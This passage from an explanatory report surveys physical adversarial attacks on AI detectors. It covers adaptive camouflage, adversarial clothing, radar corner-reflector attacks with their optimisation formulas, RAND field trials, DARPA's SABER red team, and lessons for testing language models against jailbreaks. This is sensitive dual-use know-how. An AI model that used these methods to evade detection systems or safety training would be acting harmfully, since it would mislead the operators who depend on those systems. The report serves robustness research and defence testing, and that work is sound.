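All of those figures come from simulated images. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harbin Institute of Technology, argues that camouflage such as *FCA*, which is designed on a single surrogate model, fits that model too closely and quickly loses its effect on detectors of a different design. The study proposes optimising against several dissimilar detectors at once.

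CephCam, which researchers at Tsinghua and Peking universities described in *Nature Communications* on 26 October 2026, takes the same precaution but also aims to fool people. Patterns that confuse a detector often look odd enough to attract people's attention. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian trade-press article, *Невидим для человека и для ИИ* ("Invisible to humans and AI"), that CephCam samples the surrounding colours with a camera, computes a pattern that both matches them and disrupts detectors, and shows it on screens. In an online-style search task, 112 volunteers found fewer of the camouflaged cars, and took longer to find them, than with the best alternatives.

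The physical prototype is a one-twelfth scale model Land Rover with three OLED screens on the bonnet, doors and roof. It sends its heavy computing to a server with ten graphics cards. A real vehicle would need far larger screens, bright enough for daylight, and either a radio link or a lot of onboard computing power.

Static patterns have already been tried at full size. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports an attempt to confuse Flock cameras, which record passing vehicles in the United States. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) reports that the researcher, Bill Swearingen, makes patterns for clothing and car wraps that can hinder some surveillance algorithms.

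### How well do defences hold now?

The best physical evidence comes from clothing. For a 2025 Tsinghua University study, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues printed patterned shirts and trousers. They filmed two people turning in front of a camera in these clothes and counted the frames in which a detector missed the wearer. One outfit hid its wearer from the undefended detector in 96% of frames, and had a success rate of at least 64.84% against each of the nine defences they tried.

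Adversarial training came out best, but it worked far less well against clothes designed to beat it. Although the detector had trained only on faint noise of up to 4/255, it missed just 5.47% of frames when the clothes had been designed for an undefended detector. When Zhang and colleagues designed clothes against the trained detector itself, it missed 76.56%. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with printed-style patches and also found that attacks tailored to a defence can substantially bypass it.

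Training against a broader range of attacks helps. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on small, strong patches and faint noise over the whole image at the same time. They tested it against two kinds of adversarial clothing designed with the defence in mind, and measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding people and penalises false alarms.

| Training | First clothing attack | Second clothing attack |
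|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint noise only | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Both (*PBCAT*) | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The detector never saw clothing attacks in training, so this is real generalisation. It suggests an experiment for radar, which is to train one classifier on both reflectors and PGD noise. But the gains depend on the detector. With DN-DETR, a newer design, the same method scored 56.8 against the second attack and only 16.8 against the first.

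Most of these scores come from rendered images. The defended detector was also tested on four videos of real clothing and found the wearer in most frames. Li and colleagues consider digital tests sufficient because printing errors and changing light weaken a real attack. The clothing experiment at Tsinghua gives some reason to doubt this. Jedi, a defence that looks for patches with unusually complex texture, ranked first of nine against the rendered version of the outfit but fifth against the real one. Zhang and colleagues attribute its good digital score to unrealistic rendering. Radar researchers could be misjudging their defences in the same way, because they have so far tested their reflectors only in simulation.

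## What does this work mean for military AI and for AI safety research?

### What Chinese defence experts say about unreliable AI

Chinese defence experts have much the same worries about the reliability of military AI as American ones. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, reviewed 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Of these, 20 came from the PLA and its academies and 16 from the defence industry. The writers described AI systems as hard to explain, unpredictable and fragile. Some feared that such systems could strike civilians or friendly troops, or start a war by mistake.

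Many of the complaints concern data. China has not fought a war in over forty years, so it has little combat data to train on, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still keeps some of its data on paper. Others pointed out that enemy deception would make it hard even to label battlefield data correctly. They also complained that China lacks agreed testing standards and that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario.

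Adversarial examples are a small part of this discussion. Bresnick's table lists eight concerns about explainability and only two about robustness and security. The study mentions adversarial examples twice, both times citing a 2020 article by Zeng Zilin about the US Army's use of AI.

NUDT is the most common affiliation in the 59 articles, with 14 entries. The entries probably count authors rather than articles, because five defence-industry institutes on the same list have 23 entries between them, although the industry produced only 16 of the articles. None of the researchers behind the 2024 NUDT radar paper appears in Bresnick's notes, possibly because the search covered articles in a Chinese database that mentioned AI together with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. The study therefore shows that people at NUDT were writing about military AI and its obstacles, but not that their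 concerns prompted the radar research.

Bresnick also warns that the authors may not know about secret programmes and may censor themselves. Because the study selected articles that discuss obstacles, it cannot show how common such doubts are among Chinese experts.

The NUDT experiments described so far used research datasets and stored images. None involved a radar in military service, and none provides evidence of a link to a fielded system. Bresnick cites earlier findings that the PLA is buying AI for target recognition, but they don't show whether any of that software uses NUDT's methods.

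### Would such attacks work in the field?

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from American cameras, radar and radio interception. They concluded that adversarial attacks of this kind pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and cheaper methods often work better.

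Their field trial used a Jeep, printed patches and a camera drone. The researchers designed the patches with full knowledge of three detection models. When they added the patches to the images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patches interfered with detection only when the drone was below about 100 feet. From higher up, the camera could no longer make out the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from a distant aircraft could take a patch the size of a football field.

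They add that even a patch with a 99% success rate would not hide a moving vehicle from video. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still spot the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to track it. This calculation assumes that failures are evenly spread, but consecutive frames look almost the same, so the failures would probably come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

The RAND radar test is closest to NUDT's work. Zhang and colleagues simulated a corner reflector one foot wide at the centre of each vehicle in a set of MSTAR scenes. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. When the researchers retrained the detector on images with the central reflector, its score recovered to 56%, and they concluded that the tactic was a poor one. They also noted that bright spots might prompt a human to look more closely.

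That recovery is less reassuring than it looks, because the reflector was always in the same place. When Peng and colleagues at NUDT tested their own reflector-trained network against the most damaging reflectors they could find, three reflectors still cut its accuracy by more than half. The two studies measured different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that retraining works well against a fixed attack and less well against an opponent who adapts. The NUDT attack, SMGAA, also limits how bright each reflector can be, which partly answers the objection about bright spots.

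RAND's case for cheaper tricks is strongest for sound. Zhang and colleagues tested software that identifies speakers in intercepted calls. It was right 82% of the time on Mandarin recordings. A sophisticated adversarial attack, which adds static too faint to hear, lowered this to 70%, while ordinary white noise lowered it to 56% and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. Cutting the sampling rate by just 10% reduced accuracy considerably, although people could not hear the difference. However, the adversarial attack was designed for a different kind of software, which put it at a disadvantage. The researchers also expected adversarial attacks on speech systems to become more practical, because newer ones needed less knowledge of the model and worked over the air.

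Keeping the model and its training data secret gave little protection in another RAND experiment. On a standard set of small photographs, an attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, while an attacker with neither the model nor its training data cut it to 18%. In the NUDT radar tests, by contrast, the attack was roughly half as successful without access to real images. The data may explain the difference, since radar simulations differ from real radar images in many ways. In the RAND test, blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor reduced the damage by only two percentage points.

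Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor, because a printed patch that fools a camera has no effect on a radar. The 2021 NUDT review partly counters this by altering matched camera and radar images together, though only as digital files. Sensors can also fail together without an attacker. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her previous movements each time, leaving too little information to predict that she would cross the car's path.

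### Low risk or unknown risk?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, also says on its *SABER* page that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. But it adds that the military has only a limited ability to check its deployed systems for such weaknesses, so the risks remain "largely unknown".

The RAND evidence doesn't rule out this more cautious reading. The drone trial involved one vehicle and three models, two of which were not designed for desert scenes. Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide objects. They left decoys, which create false detections, to later work. They also argue that a defender can usually fix a model quickly once someone notices an attack. But noticing it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts, and their diagram of the process includes no fixed time for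 this step.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to supply better evidence. The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to test ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that the team would combine physical attacks, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare. It proposed to test the hypothesis that a team with these tools will assess battlefield systems more effectively than one without them. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the programme should last about two years. Military & Aerospace Electronics, in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems.

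Combining a network break-in with a physical attack could change RAND's conclusion. Zhang and colleagues considered only physical attacks because they reasoned that an enemy inside the network could do worse things than alter images. But a hacker could also steal the model's weights and pass them to someone designing reflectors. The designer would then have much of the knowledge that RAND assumes attackers lack, and the break-in might go unnoticed.

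An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), worked on general defences and shared tools for testing them. SABER examines what happens to a particular vehicle or aircraft when someone attacks it, and both sides of this debate lack that evidence.

Other assessments differ mainly on where to focus effort. In 2019 the Belfer Center at Harvard listed the military among the five areas most immediately affected by attacks on AI. Much like RAND, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that academic attacks may fail in real conditions, and that someone with access to the computers can often achieve more by ordinary hacking. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that the design of the wider system can often contain the danger, and explains when a robust model is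 worth pursuing.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection but recommends that testers also attack the AI component. Although Zhang and colleagues at RAND judge the risk to be low, they similarly advise the Pentagon to develop robust models and set up teams that can respond quickly to attacks.

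### An American version of the reflector attack

US military researchers also design attacks on radar recognition, and at least one of their papers builds directly on NUDT's work. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) came from the University of Southern California and the US Army's research laboratory, which funded the study. The researchers used NUDT's SMGAA method as the baseline they tried to outperform.

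Their main objection is to where SMGAA puts its reflectors. The area behind a vehicle is dark in a radar image because little of the radar's pulse reaches it. A reflector there would hardly show up, yet SMGAA can add a bright spot to that part of the image. This casts some doubt on the fooling rates from 2022, because the NUDT searches that did best began on the vehicle or in its shadow. Peng and colleagues reported the results for those two starting areas together, so it is unclear how much of the success came from reflectors that could not work in practice.

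Ye and colleagues therefore keep every reflector on the vehicle. Their method, the On-Target Scatterer Attack, looks for the set of N reflectors Θ that maximises

L(f(x + I(Θ)), y) + (λ/N) Σ S(pᵢ).

The first term is the classifier's loss on the altered image, as in SMGAA. The second is the average of a score S for each reflector's position pᵢ, and λ sets how much that score counts. S depends on the distance from the reflector to every pixel of the vehicle:

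S(p) = min( Σⱼ exp(−‖p − qⱼ‖² / 2σ²), S_max ),

where the qⱼ are the vehicle's pixels and σ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. Anywhere on the vehicle, the score reaches its maximum S_max and stays flat, so the search is free to follow the loss. If a reflector drifts off the edge, the score drops and its gradient pulls the reflector back.

On 100 MSTAR images and nine classifiers, the new attack succeeded much more often than SMGAA. The comparison favours the new attack, though, because Ye and colleagues deleted any reflector that lay off the vehicle before counting successes, and SMGAA was not designed to keep reflectors on the vehicle. They simulated everything, as NUDT did, and considered only stationary vehicles seen from known directions. Reflectors fixed to the hull would move with the vehicle, which they see as a step towards attacks on moving targets.

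Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), at Central South University, a civilian university in Changsha, go further in their criticism. In *SAR-AE-SFP*, they use the term "pseudo physics" for attacks that add modelled reflectors to a single still image, including the one by Ye and colleagues. Their own method changes how strongly each small surface of a three-dimensional vehicle model reflects radar waves, then simulates the echoes and forms a new image. The simulator doesn't provide gradients, so they estimate the gradients by changing the surfaces slightly and measuring how the classifier's loss changes.

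In effect, the method makes the vehicle's surfaces reflect more like the ground around it. Cui and colleagues report that it beats attacks on image files by over 30% on one family of networks and over 13% on another. But an army would need coatings with the right properties, and RAND dismissed radar-absorbing paint as too costly for ground vehicles. A coating that blends a tank into the ground might also hide it from a human analyst, in which case it would be ordinary camouflage with a new way of choosing the pattern.

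### What carries over to AI safety

Both of these follow-up papers are about radar, as expected, since a formula for how a metal corner reflects radar doesn't apply to testing a chatbot. Radar research has clearly borrowed from ordinary computer vision, though. All six attacks that Peng and colleagues compared in 2024, when they asked how much an attacker loses without real images, came from that field.

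Adversarial robustness is only one part of AI safety, concerned with mistakes that an outsider causes on purpose. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, must also deal with harmful behaviour that nobody provoked. Measuring how often altered pictures of tanks fool a model doesn't provide evidence about such behaviour.

Some of the NUDT researchers' methods are still useful more widely, such as stating exactly what the attacker knows and how they could have learned it. For radar, Peng and colleagues conclude that the attacker has neither the model nor its training images. Attackers have more access to many language models. Anyone can send questions to a public chatbot, or download an open-weight model and compute its gradients. A full-knowledge attack is therefore the right test for an open-weight model, even though it may be unrealistically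 strong for a military radar.

The limit on the size of the change matters less for language models, because someone seeking a harmful answer can rewrite the whole request without keeping it close to an innocent one. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* credits a 2018 paper by Brown and others with the general point that real attackers can exceed the usual limits on perturbation size.

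The NUDT defence experiment has a clearer lesson for safety testing, because training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other. A developer who trains a language model to resist certain kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around its safety training) should test it on kinds left out of the training. The radar result shows how badly a good score on familiar attacks can mislead, though it doesn't prove that language models would fail in the same way. RAND's experiment with sound suggests including crude attacks too, since the simplest changes did the most damage.

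The 2024 method for improving a surrogate model could be useful outside radar, because comparing gradients on clean and noisy images doesn't require a radar formula. Developers of driving software and robots also train on simulated scenes, so they could try it on their vision models. It would be harder to apply to language models, because text consists of separate words or word fragments and has no direct equivalent of adding a little noise to every pixel.

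### Hiding targets and hardening models

NUDT's researchers present their attacks mainly as a way to test and strengthen recognition software. Peng and colleagues argue that adversarial examples help measure robustness and develop more resilient models. The uses they list for radar recognition include airport management, disaster warning, rescue, and the detection of smuggling, piracy and illegal fishing, as well as military surveillance.

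The same methods can help an army hide its vehicles, and in the 2024 setting the attacker is someone protecting their own. The 2021 NUDT review makes this use explicit by comparing patterns on a target's surface with traditional stealth. Ye and colleagues also describe their attack as both guidance for an adversary placing reflectors and a source of training data for stronger classifiers.

Hardening a model and concealing a vehicle are hard to separate because both require the same search. Once software has found the reflectors that most mislead a model, engineers can add the resulting images to a training set or attach metal corners to a vehicle's hull. Hardening is closer to practical use because it can begin with simulated images. Concealment also requires the reflectors to work on a real vehicle, from an angle the attacker may not know, against a model the attacker has never seen.

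Peng and colleagues released the code and model weights from the 2024 study. This probably gives an attacker little immediate help, because the networks were trained on a public dataset and an army would still need to simulate its own equipment. RAND advises the Pentagon to keep its model parameters and training data secret, but that advice concerns systems in service, not research models like these. Publication lets other laboratories check the results and test their own defences.

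Restricting this exchange of research would be difficult. The US Entity List limits what American companies may export to NUDT, but US export rules generally don't cover published research. NUDT's radar experiments rely on datasets that the US military paid for and made public, and a US Army laboratory has built on NUDT's attack.
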